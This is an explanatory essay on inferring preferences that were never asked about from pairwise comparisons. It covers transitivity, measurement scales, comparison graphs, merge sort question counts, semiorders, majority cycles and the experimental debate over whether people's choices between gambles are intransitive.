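# Inferring preferences that were never asked about: transitivity and the assumptions behind strength values

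## What does it take to infer an unasked comparison?

Economists, psychologists, health researchers and makers of decision software often measure preferences through pairwise comparisons, in which they show someone two items and ask which one the person prefers, or by how much. They can seldom ask about every pair, so they infer the missing answers from the ones they have. The inference usually relies on transitivity, the principle that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Transitivity gives only the direction of the unasked preference. Putting a number on its strength ("20 times as good", "7 points better") requires further assumptions about what the numbers represent.

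Nuño Sempere's *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions* (2021) describes a small web application for collecting such judgements and gives an example. Someone judges that A is 2 times as valuable as B, that B is 10 times as valuable as C, and that A is 100 times as valuable as C. The three answers agree on the order A, B, C, so the first two would have been enough to infer that this person values A above C. But they imply that A is 2 × 10 = 20 times as valuable as C, and the person's direct answer is five times that. Sempere concludes that the order is still fairly certain and that A is worth somewhere between 20 and 100 times as much as C. There are several methods for settling on one figure.

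He made these numbers up, but real answers show the same pattern. When people used Sempere's application to compare research documents, one chain of two answers multiplied out to 50 × 100 = 5,000, while the direct answer for the same pair was about 1,000. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) then asked six researchers to compare 15 documents. The researchers came from the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and effort to where they do most good. One researcher's chain of three answers came to 2 × 100 × 2 = 400, but the same person's direct answer was 33. The six researchers' rankings were fairly similar, however.

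### Preference, indifference and gaps

A preference is a subjective comparative evaluation: some person rates one item above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out the standard vocabulary, which starts from weak preference, "at least as good as", written ≽. A person strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. The person is indifferent (A ∼ B) when both hold. Most theory then assumes two properties:

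- **Completeness:** for any two items, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- **Transitivity:** if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Transitivity of weak preference brings the other versions with it. Strict preference is then transitive, and so is indifference.

Inferring an unasked comparison requires completeness as well as transitivity, though completeness gets less attention. The inference assumes that there is an answer to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes several kinds of gap in a person's preferences. Sometimes the person has a preference but has not worked it out, and observation, introspection or logical inference can recover it. Sometimes the gap could be resolved in more than one way, and nothing settles in advance which. Sometimes it cannot be resolved at all. For example, a person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be better or worse than the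 extinction of the giant panda. Multiplying along a chain produces a figure in all of these cases, provided the person has compared both items with some third thing. The figure for the pyramids and the panda looks just like the figure for A and C, even though it represents no preference that anybody has.

If both properties hold on a finite list of items, it is always possible to give each item a number so that A ≻ B exactly when A's number is larger than B's. Economists call such an assignment a utility function. One way to construct it is to score each item by the number of items it is at least as good as, including itself. In Sempere's example, A scores 3, B scores 2 and C scores 1. Only the order of these scores is meaningful, so A's score being three times C's does not mean that A is three times as good.

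### Direction, difference and ratio

We may want to know three things about a pair that nobody asked about: which item the person prefers, how large the gap between the two is, and how many times as good the better one is. Answering each requires the numbers to have different properties. A commonly used classification comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorts scales by how their numbers can be changed and still serve their purpose.

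On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning, so we can change them in any way that preserves the order. The order is enough to tell which of two options is preferred. On an interval scale, differences are also comparable, so we can say that A's lead over B is twice B's lead over C. Zero is a convention, and we can multiply all the numbers by a positive constant and add another constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. On a ratio scale, zero is fixed and we can only multiply by a positive constant, so it also makes sense to say that one value is twice another.

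The table shows three ways to assign values to the three items. The top row follows from two of the answers in the example, A = 2B and B = 10C. The middle row follows from A = 100C and B = 10C. The bottom row adds 99 to each value in the top row.

| Values | A | B | C | A − B | B − C | A ÷ B | A ÷ C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A = 2B, B = 10C | 20 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 20 |
| From A = 100C, B = 10C | 100 | 10 | 1 | 90 | 9 | 10 | 100 |
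| Top row plus 99 | 119 | 109 | 100 | 10 | 9 | 1.09 | 1.19 |

All three rows rank the items in the same order, so we can't tell which row fits a respondent if we know only which item they prefer in each pair. In the top row, A's lead over B is about the same as B's lead over C. In the middle row, it is ten times as large. The bottom row adds 99 to every value in the top row, which leaves the differences unchanged but takes A from 20 times as valuable as C to only about a fifth more valuable. If adding 99 to every value makes no difference on this scale, the "20 times" ratio is not information about the respondent.

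Suppes and Zinnes (1963) make the same point about temperature in *Basic Measurement Theory*. Saying that today's maximum temperature is 1.10 times yesterday's has no clear meaning until someone names the scale. The ratio of 22 °C to 20 °C is 1.10, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, 71.6 and 68, have a ratio of about 1.05. But the ratio between two temperature *differences* is the same on both scales. "7 points better" is like a difference in degrees. The number 7 depends on the unit, but the ratio of this gap to other gaps stays the same when the unit changes.

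Comparing differences also requires a different kind of judgement from the respondent. Suppes and Zinnes describe an order as a relation between two things and an ordering of differences as a relation among four, as when a listener says whether the difference in pitch between sounds a and b is at most as large as the difference between c and d. One person's consistent answers to "which do you prefer?" contain no judgement of the second kind, however many answers there are, so a researcher who wants to measure differences has to ask or assume something else. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that without an accurate way to measure pleasure, social scientists should keep to order alone. Economists who went further mostly used gambles. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to build an interval scale from a person's preferences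 among options with uncertain outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that most efforts to measure preference have aimed at interval scales. An answer of "20 times as valuable" is a ratio, so it requires more than the interval scale that the standard theory of utility provides.

Researchers have disputed whether people can judge ratios at all. A committee of the British Association, appointed in 1932, argued for years over whether anyone can measure sensation. Its test case was a loudness scale for which observers had judged the loudness ratios of pairs of tones. One member held that a law relating such numbers to physical intensity was meaningless until someone defined what it means to add sensations. Stevens, a co-author of the scale, replied that measurement does not always have to be based on physical addition, and that the loudness scale was a ratio scale within the limits of error.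 He conceded that ratio scales of psychological magnitudes are rare.

Sempere's application assumes that every piece of research on the list does more good than harm, because "50 times as valuable" has no obvious meaning when one of the items has negative value. He explains that a user who gives this answer would be indifferent between one paper as fundamental as Claude Shannon's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* and about 50 books as valuable as *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. This interpretation makes the ratio possible to check, but it assumes that the fiftieth such book adds as much value as the first.

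### Why researchers leave pairs out

Comparing every pair of n items takes n(n − 1)/2 questions, because each item can be compared with n − 1 others and A against B is the same pair as B against A. Three items take three questions, and 15 take 105. In *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026) use the 15-item example to explain why asking every question is a burden. They add that much of the effort may be wasted, because someone who only needs to find the best option gains little from comparing two poor ones.

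In a comparison graph, each item is a point, and a line joins each pair that somebody has compared. The graph is connected if one can get from any point to any other along the lines, in which case at least one chain of answers links the two items in every unasked comparison. The connected graph with the fewest lines is a spanning tree, which joins all the points without forming a loop. A spanning tree on n items has exactly n − 1 lines, as *New inconsistency indicators for incomplete pairwise comparisons matrices* (2019) notes, so 14 comparisons can connect 15 items, but removing any one of them would split the graph in two. *Combinatorial and Sampling Approaches to Determining the Priority Vector* (2026) describes each spanning tree as minimally sufficient for constructing one consistent set of values.

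Suppose A is twice as valuable as B, and D is three times as valuable as E, but nobody has compared A or B with D or E. Multiplying the values of A and B by two, or by a thousand, contradicts none of the answers, so A may be worth any number of D's. *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* (Moss, 2022) shows that, in general, the answers determine the values, up to the choice of unit, if and only if the graph is connected. *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* (Csató and Bozóki, 2026) reports the same condition for the two most popular methods of computing values from incomplete answers.

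A tree has only one path between any two items, so there is only one way to compute each missing ratio, and the resulting values reproduce every stated ratio exactly. This would happen even if the respondent's preferences were inconsistent. In the example, with only A–B and B–C on the graph, the respondent seems perfectly consistent, and 20 is the only value we can infer for A against C. The conflict appears only when the respondent also compares A with C directly, and leaving out a different question would have produced different values. The n − 1 comparisons in a tree are enough to compute the values, but checking them requires at least one more.

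A connected graph is enough when answers state a ratio, but not when they state only a direction. If a person prefers A to B and D to B, the two answers connect all three items but don't show whether the person prefers A or D. If the person instead says that A is worth 2 B's and D is worth 3 B's, we can infer that D is worth 1.5 times as much as A. Fourteen direction-only answers fix the complete order of 15 items only if they link each item with its immediate neighbour in the ranking, and the researcher does not know the neighbours beforehand. Sempere's application therefore sorts the items as it asks questions, which takes more than n − 1 questions for n items but far fewer than asking about every pair. According to Moss, one of the six researchers gave 36 answers for the 15 documents.

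### Where the inferences end up

In public health, Haagsma and Charalampous (2024), in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, had 3,994 people judge 18 pairs each from a pool of 210 health states. The aim was to produce severity weights for the disease-burden figures that guide health priorities. In multi-criteria decision-making, people rate how strongly they favour one option over another, often on a scale up to 9, and methods such as the Analytic Hierarchy Process compute priorities from the ratings. Csató and Bozóki give the example of comparing summer houses. Research funders could use comparisons like the ones Sempere collected to judge what past projects were worth. The same mathematics can also be used to rank competitors who never met. At the 2010 Chess Olympiad, for example, 149 teams played 810 matches, while 11,026 pairings were possible.

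Respondents in the Dutch study said only which of two hypothetical people was healthier. The published weights range from 0.007 for mild distance vision impairment to 0.741 for admission to intensive care, a ratio of about a hundred, though no respondent stated a ratio. Haagsma and Charalampous derived the weights by statistically modelling how often people chose each state and anchoring the results to an earlier set of weights.

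Anyone who relies on an inferred preference has two questions to answer: when do answers about A and B and about B and C settle A and C, and if the inference produces a number, what does that number mean? Suppes and Zinnes put a similar pair of questions at the foundation of all measurement: whether the structure of the observations justifies assigning numbers to them, and how much freedom remains in choosing those numbers. For the respondent in the example, the inferred order holds, but the inferred value of 20 contradicts the person's own answer of 100. Even if the two numbers had agreed, we would still need to show that "times as valuable" describes more than how the person filled in the form.

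## When does transitivity settle which of two items is preferred?

Transitivity settles which of two items is preferred, without asking, whenever a chain of stated preferences runs from one to the other with every step pointing the same way. The stated preferences and all those that follow from them in this way form the transitive closure of the answers. Suppose someone is comparing five items, A to E, which make ten pairs, and always has a strict preference. The table shows how the closure changes over six answers.

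| Answer | What else follows | Pairs still open | Orders still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A ≻ B | nothing | 9 pairs | 60 |
| 2. B ≻ C | A ≻ C | 7 pairs | 20 |
| 3. D ≻ E | nothing | 6 pairs | 10 |
| 4. C ≻ E | A ≻ E, B ≻ E | A–D, B–D, C–D | 4 |
| 5. B ≻ D | A ≻ D | C–D | 2 |
| 6. D ≻ C | nothing | none | 1 |

Updating the closure takes a single rule. When the person prefers X to Y, X and every item already above X go above Y and every item already below Y. The fourth answer put C above E. A and B were already above C, so they go above E too, and one question has settled three pairs.

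The first four answers form a spanning tree, but they give only the direction of each preference, so D ranks above E but could still be first, second, third or fourth. Two more answers produce the order A, B, D, C, E. The person has answered six questions in total, and the preferences for the other four pairs follow by transitivity.

Two of the six answers are redundant. B ≻ C follows from B ≻ D and D ≻ C, and D ≻ E follows from D ≻ C and C ≻ E. The researcher could not have known this when asking. The other four answers, A ≻ B, B ≻ D, D ≻ C and C ≻ E, cover the four pairs of neighbours in the final ranking.

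### Why the neighbours matter

If a person's preferences over any list of items are strict, complete and transitive, their answers determine the whole order if and only if the person has compared every pair of items next to each other in that order.

Suppose a person's ranking is X₁ ≻ X₂ ≻ … ≻ Xₙ. If they have compared every pair of neighbours, a chain Xᵢ ≻ Xᵢ₊₁ ≻ … ≻ Xⱼ links any item to any lower one, and transitivity settles the pair. Now suppose that nobody asked about one pair of neighbours, Xᵢ and Xᵢ₊₁. If we swap the two, every other pair keeps its order, because no item lies between them. All the answers therefore fit both rankings, and we can't tell from the answers which is right.

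Readers can use this to check a published ranking by seeing whether the respondent compared each item with the next. If the respondent didn't compare two neighbouring items, their order is a guess. Rankings from surveys that choose pairs at random will nearly always contain such guesses. For example, 15 items form 105 pairs. If a coin toss decides whether to ask about each pair, the respondent answers about 50 questions, but the chance that these include all 14 pairs of neighbours is 1 in 2¹⁴, or 1 in 16,384.

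A researcher who already has a good guess at the ranking can confirm it with 14 questions, but finding it from scratch takes more.

### How many questions it takes

The last column of the table shows why so many questions are needed. Five items have 5! = 120 possible orders. Each question divides the remaining orders into two groups, one for each answer, and the larger group contains at least half of them. In the worst case, every answer leaves the larger group. So for n items, k answers are certain to identify a single order only if 2ᵏ is at least n!, or equivalently, if k is at least log₂(n!). For five items, that means at least seven questions. The person in the table needed only six because the second and fourth answers happened to leave the smaller group.

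Fifteen items have about 1.31 trillion possible orders. Forty yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2⁴⁰ cases, about 1.10 trillion, so any method needs at least 41 questions in the worst case. Peczarski (2011), in *Towards Optimal Sorting of 16 Elements*, reports that the minimum is 42, which he established with a computer search that took about 17,500 hours of processor time. The minimum for sixteen items was unknown until Stober and Weiß (2022), in *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements*, showed that it is 46, not 45 as the computer scientist Donald Knuth had conjectured.

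Nobody needs the perfect method to get close to these numbers. Sempere's application uses merge sort, a standard computer science algorithm, which works as follows:

1. Split the list into two halves, split those in turn, and continue until every list contains one item.
2. Merge the lists back together in pairs. To merge two sorted lists, ask the person to compare their top items, move the preferred one to the end of a new list, and repeat with the items now on top.
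3. When one of the two lists runs out, add what is left of the other to the end of the new list without asking anything further.

Each question in a merge places one item, and the last item needs no question, so merging lists with m items between them takes at most m − 1 questions. With 15 items, forming pairs takes 7 questions. The next round forms one list of three and three lists of four, which takes at most 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 11. Forming lists of seven and eight takes at most 13, and the final merge takes at most 14, for a total of at most 45. Suchenek (2017), in *Elementary Yet Precise Worst-case Analysis of MergeSort*, derives the exact maximum for any n, which is n⌈log₂ n⌉ − 2^⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

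Some orders take fewer questions because lists run out early during merging. Merge sort can rank 15 items with as few as 28 questions, and the researcher who ranked 15 documents with 36 answers was within its range. For 1,000 items, any method needs at least 8,530 questions in the worst case, and merge sort needs at most 8,977, compared with 499,500 for asking about every pair. The logarithm in the common estimate of "about n log n" comparisons is to base 2, because each answer at best halves the number of possible orders. Using base 10 would give 3,000 for 1,000 items, which is too low.

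With merge sort, the researcher never asks a question whose answer already follows from earlier answers. Suppose x and y are the top items remaining in the two lists being merged. If x ≻ y already followed, there would be a chain of earlier preferences from x down to y. Somewhere in that chain, the person would have preferred x, or an item below it in x's list, to an item in y's list. But an item that wins a comparison leaves its list at once, and neither x nor anything below it has left. So there is no such chain, and the same reasoning rules out a chain from y to x.

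*Simple comparison polling to create utility functions* notes that this prevents loops such as A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A. It prevents them even when respondents are careless, so the absence of loops isn't evidence that the answers are right. The choice of pairs also affects any strengths computed from the answers.

### Differences too small to notice

So far the person has always had a strict preference. Many surveys also allow "no preference", which is much less useful for inference because indifference isn't always transitive. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, gives the example of someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. There are 401 cups, the first with one cube and each of the others with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. Nobody can taste a hundredth of a cube, so the person is indifferent between each cup and the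 next. If indifference were transitive, they would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but they prefer the first.

Luce called this pattern of preference a semiorder. For a finite list, we can describe it by giving each item a value and assuming that the person prefers one item to another only if its value is higher by more than some threshold δ. Suppose the coffee drinker can't notice a difference smaller than half a cube. They have no preference between 1.0 and 1.4 cubes, or between 1.4 and 1.8, but they prefer 1.0 to 1.8. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* points out more generally that if any difference is too small to notice, indifference can't be transitive. It describes the standard model of choice as an idealisation that sets the smallest noticeable difference to zero.

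Strict preferences are still transitive in a semiorder. If A's value is more than δ above B's and B's is more than δ above C's, then A's is more than 2δ above C's. We can infer less if the person prefers A to B but has no preference between B and C. A's value is then more than δ above B's, and C's is at most δ above B's, so A is more valuable than C, but possibly by too little to notice. We can infer that the person doesn't prefer C to A, but not that they prefer A to C.

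Transitivity cannot settle the order of two neighbours in a ranking, so the person has to compare them directly. Neighbours also tend to be close in value, which makes these the comparisons in which the person is most likely to notice no difference. If the survey forces a choice, the order of those neighbours may be arbitrary.

### Items that a person cannot rank

People may also say "no preference" because they can't rank the two items at all. The philosopher Ruth Chang gives the example of choosing between a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher, where neither seems better. If the lawyer's salary rises by $1,000, the legal career is better than it was, but it may still not seem better than philosophy.

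Philosophers call the reasoning from such cases the small-improvement argument. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, sets it out step by step. Write a for the legal career, a⁺ for the improved version and b for philosophy:

1. The person prefers neither a nor b to the other.
2. They prefer a⁺ to a.
3. They do not prefer a⁺ to b.
4. If they were indifferent between a and b, then a⁺ ≻ a and a ∼ b would give a⁺ ≻ b by transitivity, which contradicts step 3.
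5. So they are not indifferent between a and b, and since they prefer neither, completeness fails.

Raleigh objects that the argument works equally well in reverse. Someone who starts from completeness can conclude from step 1 that the person is indifferent between a and b, and then steps 2 and 3 show that transitivity fails. The example is a reason to give up either completeness or transitivity, but it doesn't show which. Another philosopher, Donald Regan, would keep both and deny that a fully rational person could make these three judgements. In his view, such a person should say only that they are uncertain which career is better.

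I think the dispute matters less for inference than for the theory of rationality.

Whichever diagnosis is right, if a person prefers a⁺ to a and answers "no preference" between a and b, a researcher can't safely conclude that the person prefers a⁺ to b.

An unnoticed difference could also explain Chang's example, if philosophy lies between the two legal careers and within the threshold of both. A second raise would help distinguish the explanations. Suppose the person prefers the salary after each raise to the salary before it. In a semiorder, the legal career with both raises is then more than 2δ above the original, so philosophy can't be within δ of both. The person must either prefer the legal career with both raises to philosophy or prefer philosophy to the original legal career. If they still have no preference in either comparison, a fixed threshold can't be the whole explanation.

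The amendment doesn't have to be an improvement. *Small amendment arguments* (Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) describes a music lover who has no preference between a 1966 performance of *Tristan und Isolde* and Bob Dylan's first Amsterdam concert of 2009. She is indifferent between that concert and Dylan's second one, but she prefers the second to the opera. An observer who knows only this can tell that her preferences aren't both complete and transitive, but not which property they lack. Her strict preferences still contain no cycle, so there is at least one option to which she prefers nothing else, and that may be all she needs to choose.

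If software stores "no preference" as "equal value", there may be no set of values that fits a person's answers. *Why Not Subagents* gives the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If "no preference" meant equal value, anchovy would equal both mushroom and pepperoni, so mushroom would equal pepperoni, contrary to what the person said.

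The next table compares what we can infer under two sets of assumptions. In the middle column, we assume that "no preference" means equal value and that weak preference is transitive. In the right-hand column, we assume only that strict preference is transitive, which allows for both unnoticed differences and items that the person can't rank.

| Answers | "No preference" means equal value | Only strict preference chains |
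|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B and B ≻ C | A ≻ C | A ≻ C |
| A ≻ B, no preference between B and C | A ≻ C | The person does not prefer C to A |
| No preference between A and B, or between B and C | A and C are equal | Nothing about A and C |

The middle row of the right-hand column has a short proof. If the person preferred C to A, transitivity and A ≻ B would imply C ≻ B, but they have said they have no preference between B and C.

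### Majorities can go round in circles

Researchers often combine the answers of many people and treat what the majority prefers as the group's preference. The majority's preferences can be intransitive even if every member of the group has a strict, complete and transitive ranking. For example, three voters might have the rankings A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A and C ≻ A ≻ B. Two of the three prefer A to B, and two prefer B to C, but two also prefer C to A. Someone who used transitivity to infer the majority's preference between A and C from the other two comparisons would wrongly conclude that the majority prefers A.

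Transitivity settles which item most people prefer when the majorities are large enough. If 80% of people prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, then at most 20% + 25% = 45% reject one or both of these preferences. At least 55% therefore hold both, and because each person's preferences are transitive, they all prefer A to C. In general, if the shares are p and q, at least p + q − 1 of the group must prefer A to C, which is more than half whenever the two shares add up to more than 150%. In the three-voter example they add up to only 133%, which guarantees that at least a third of the voters prefer A to C, and exactly a third do. If different people answer the two questions, the same calculation applies to the population they represent, with an allowance for sampling error.

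Majority cycles may be rare in practice for some kinds of items. *Carrot and Stick* (2024), a paper about paying people to give truthful comparisons, checked a selected part of a dataset in which people had ranked types of sushi. The majority preferences were transitive in every set of three items. The majority for the best item over the worst was larger than both of the other majorities in 69% of these sets, so the size of the majority didn't always grow along the chain. The paper suggests that transitivity may be slightly weaker in the full dataset, where people's backgrounds differ more.

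### Should preferences be transitive at all?

Some philosophers, including Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin, reject transitivity even for strict comparisons, using spectrum arguments. One such argument starts with a choice between a year of agony and many years of very slightly milder pain. Most people judge the longer pain to be worse. The step is then repeated, with the pain a little milder and much longer each time, until it is a faint ache that lasts for an immense time. If "worse than" were transitive, the ache would be worse than the year of agony, which many people find unbelievable. Unlike the coffee drinker, these people make a strict judgement at every step, so if they are right, even an inference from a chain of strict preferences can be wrong. Defenders of transitivity usually reply that one of the judgements must be mistaken. Many of them suspect the final judgement, that the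 ache is not worse than the agony, because people have a poor grasp of enormous durations.

The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a little to exchange an item for one they prefer. Starting with A, they pay to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. They now have what they started with and less money. Critics answer that someone who foresaw the whole series could refuse the first trade, and that the loss shows at most that acting on such preferences is unwise, not that "better than" is transitive. The argument also has less force against intransitive indifference, since someone who prefers neither of two items doesn't have to accept a swap between them. Even if the argument succeeds, it gives people a reason to revise cyclic preferences, but a particular respondent may not have done so.

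## What if the answers contain errors or cycles?

People misread questions, press the wrong button and change their minds. Merge sort compares each pair at most once, so a single wrong answer can misplace an item relative to several others without causing a contradiction.

Suppose someone's true ranking of eight items is A to H in alphabetical order, and merge sort has already produced two correct lists: A, F, G, H and B, C, D, E. The final merge starts with A against B, and the person correctly picks A. F is now at the top of the first list, so the next question is F against B, and the person clicks F by mistake. F goes into second place, and no later question involves it. The remaining answers are all correct, and the result is A, F, B, C, D, E, G, H.

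The sort took 14 answers, one of them wrong. Transitivity supplied the other 14 pairs, and three of those are wrong too, because F now ranks above C, D and E. All 28 pairs are consistent with each other. If the researcher also asks about E and F and the person prefers E, the answers form a loop: F ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ E ≻ F. At least one of these five answers must be wrong if the person's preferences are transitive, but the loop doesn't show which.

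The damage from a wrong answer depends on how far apart the two items are in the true ranking. A mistake between neighbours reverses only that pair, and mistakes are probably most common between items that are close in value. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) gives the example of people who lift a 100-gram coin and a 105-gram coin once each and judge the lighter one to be heavier about 20% of the time. Even a lower error rate makes at least one mistake likely over a whole survey. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 14 are right is 23%, and for 36 answers it is about 2%.

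Asking about every pair would expose many slips, but the number of cycles doesn't reliably show how many slips there were. A slip between neighbours in the ranking causes no cycle, while a slip between distant items can cause many. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) imagine someone who ranks items numbered 0 to 101 and prefers higher numbers, with one exception. If they prefer 0 to 2, there is one cycle of three items. If they instead prefer 0 to 101, there are 100 such cycles, one for each item in between.

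### Transitivity for choice frequencies

If a researcher asks about the same pair many times, we can record how often the person chooses each item. Write p(A, B) for the probability that they choose A over B. There are three common ways to extend transitivity to these probabilities. Each applies when p(A, B) and p(B, C) are both at least 50%:

- **Weak stochastic transitivity:** p(A, C) is also at least 50%.
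- **Moderate stochastic transitivity:** p(A, C) is at least as large as the smaller of the other two.
- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** p(A, C) is at least as large as the larger of the other two.

A fourth condition, the triangle inequality, requires p(A, C) to be at least p(A, B) + p(B, C) − 1, the same bound that applied to majorities in a group. The table shows the lowest value of p(A, C) that each condition allows.

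| p(A, B) and p(B, C) | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 50% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 80% and 70% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 50% |
| 67% and 67% | 50% | 67% | 67% | 33% |

Strong stochastic transitivity lets us infer the most about an unasked pair, but it is also the strongest assumption. It holds if the probability of choosing an item depends only on how far its value is above the other's, as in the Bradley–Terry model and the simplest version of Thurstone's. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) gives an example of how it can fail. Someone chooses a trip to Rome over a trip to Paris half the time. They always choose Rome plus $1 over Rome alone, but they still choose Rome plus $1 over Paris only half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require them to choose Rome plus $1 over Paris every time. The weak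 and moderate versions allow 50%, as does the triangle inequality.

### Cycles without intransitive preferences

A person whose preferences are always transitive can still violate weak stochastic transitivity, though it may seem the safest of these assumptions. In an example from Regenwetter and colleagues, a student named Jim repeatedly offers his advisor a choice of two places to meet. She chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each 20 times out of 30. Jim concludes that her preferences are irrational.

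In fact, she always chooses the place closer to where she has just taught. Her order is alumni center, library, coffee shop on Mondays; library, coffee shop, alumni center on Wednesdays; and coffee shop, alumni center, library on Fridays. Her ranking is transitive each day, and the cycle appears only when Jim pools the days, just as three voters with transitive rankings can produce a cyclic majority. Her choices satisfy the triangle inequality, since 67% + 67% − 33% is about 100%.

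Another student, Bob, has an advisor who chooses the alumni center over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni center over the coffee shop 70% of the time. These figures satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but violate the triangle inequality, which requires the last figure to be at least 80%, so no mixture of transitive rankings can produce them. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that only Bob's advisor could be irrational.

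But the same figures could come from someone with a fixed ranking who sometimes makes mistakes. Birnbaum describes a person who always prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but answers wrongly 10% of the time on those two pairs and 30% of the time on X against Z. This person's choice frequencies are 90%, 90% and 70%. The triangle inequality tests transitivity only if every answer reflects what the person prefers at that moment.

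It can also miss intransitive preferences. Birnbaum compares two imaginary people who each judge three pairs in 100 rounds. The first has the ranking A ≻ B ≻ C in 33 rounds, C ≻ A ≻ B in 33 and B ≻ C ≻ A in 34. The second is intransitive in every round, with the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A in 66 rounds and the reverse cycle in 34. The first chooses A over B 66% of the time, B over C 67% and A over C 33%. The second person's figures are nearly the same, at 66%, 66% and 34%. To tell these people apart, a researcher has to look at which answers each person gave in the same round.

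### Tversky's gambles

The experimental debate began with the psychologist Amos Tversky, who reported in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) that some people's choices between gambles were consistently cyclic. He used five gambles in which a larger prize came with a lower chance of winning. In Regenwetter and colleagues' version, with prizes in 2007 dollars, the gambles ranged from a 7/24 chance of $28.00 to an 11/24 chance of $22.40. Each step added 1/24 to the chance of winning and took $1.40 off the prize.

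Tversky suspected that people ignore small differences in probability, so they would choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles. The chance of winning differs by 4/24 between the first and last gambles, which is too much to ignore, so there they would choose the better odds. This rule is called a lexicographic semiorder. Even strict preferences can form a cycle under it, because the person prefers the larger prize when the odds are close, whereas Luce's coffee drinker had no preference between neighbouring cups.

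Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to cycles. They judged each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other gambles in between so that they wouldn't remember their answers. He counted a person as preferring whichever gamble they chose more than half the time, so he was testing weak stochastic transitivity. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed his data with a more suitable statistical test and found that only one of the violations was significant. Researchers largely overlooked their reanalysis. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's.

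Regenwetter and colleagues then tested the same data against the triangle inequality. Six of the eight participants violated it, but only one did so significantly. Regenwetter's team repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of five gambles. Each student made 818 choices. One student violated the triangle inequality significantly, in two of the three sets. The researchers concluded that there was little evidence of intransitive preferences.

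To check that their test could detect violations, they simulated data from 1,000 sets of choice probabilities that violated the triangle inequality, and the test rejected 76.6% of them. But this check doesn't address Birnbaum's second imaginary person, whose choice frequencies satisfy the inequality even though their preferences are always cyclic.

Tversky's design also didn't let people say they had no preference. Someone who answers three pairs at random produces a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cyclic. So people who find the gambles about equally good can produce many cycles without having cyclic preferences.

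### Asking every question twice

Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, uses repeated questions to measure how often people make errors. It assumes that a person's true preferences stay the same during a short session, so if they answer the same question differently the second time, one of the answers is an error. Let e be the probability of an error on a given pair. Two answers differ when exactly one is wrong, which has probability 2e(1 − e) whichever item the person prefers. If 18% of repeated answers differ, e is 10%.

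Three options form three pairs, so there are eight possible patterns of true preference, two of them cyclic. Asking about each pair twice gives 64 possible combinations of answers. From the frequencies of these combinations, the researcher can estimate how often the person holds each pattern, then test whether the two cyclic patterns have a frequency of zero.

Suppose a person truly prefers A to B to C and makes errors 10% of the time on each pair. Two cycles are possible in a single round. The person produces one by getting only A against C wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1%, and the other by getting only A against C right, which has probability 0.9%. They will therefore answer in a cycle about one time in eleven. But the chance that they give the same cycle in both rounds of a session is only about 0.7%, so a repeated cycle is much stronger evidence of intransitive preferences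 than a single one.

Regenwetter and colleagues' test doesn't use this information. It treats every answer as an independent draw from the same mixture of rankings. Birnbaum found that, in Regenwetter and colleagues' data, 15 of the 18 participants gave more similar answers in rounds that were close together than in rounds far apart. This suggests that people's preferences changed gradually during the experiment.

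Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs*, found larger changes. In their first experiment, 10 of 51 people answered a block of 20 questions with perfect consistency and later gave the opposite answer to all 20. If each answer were an independent coin toss, two particular blocks would differ in this way less than one time in a million. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, objected that Birnbaum's statistical tests for dependence had unknown error rates. Birnbaum answered that his 5% test had an error rate of 4.7% in the simulations in *Reply*. Even without those tests, the complete reversals are difficult to explain as independent draws.

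### How often are preferences intransitive?

The two sides agree that few people show the cycles Tversky described. *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) tested 327 people on a version of his gambles with larger prizes and used the true-and-error model to estimate that about 1% had cyclic preferences.

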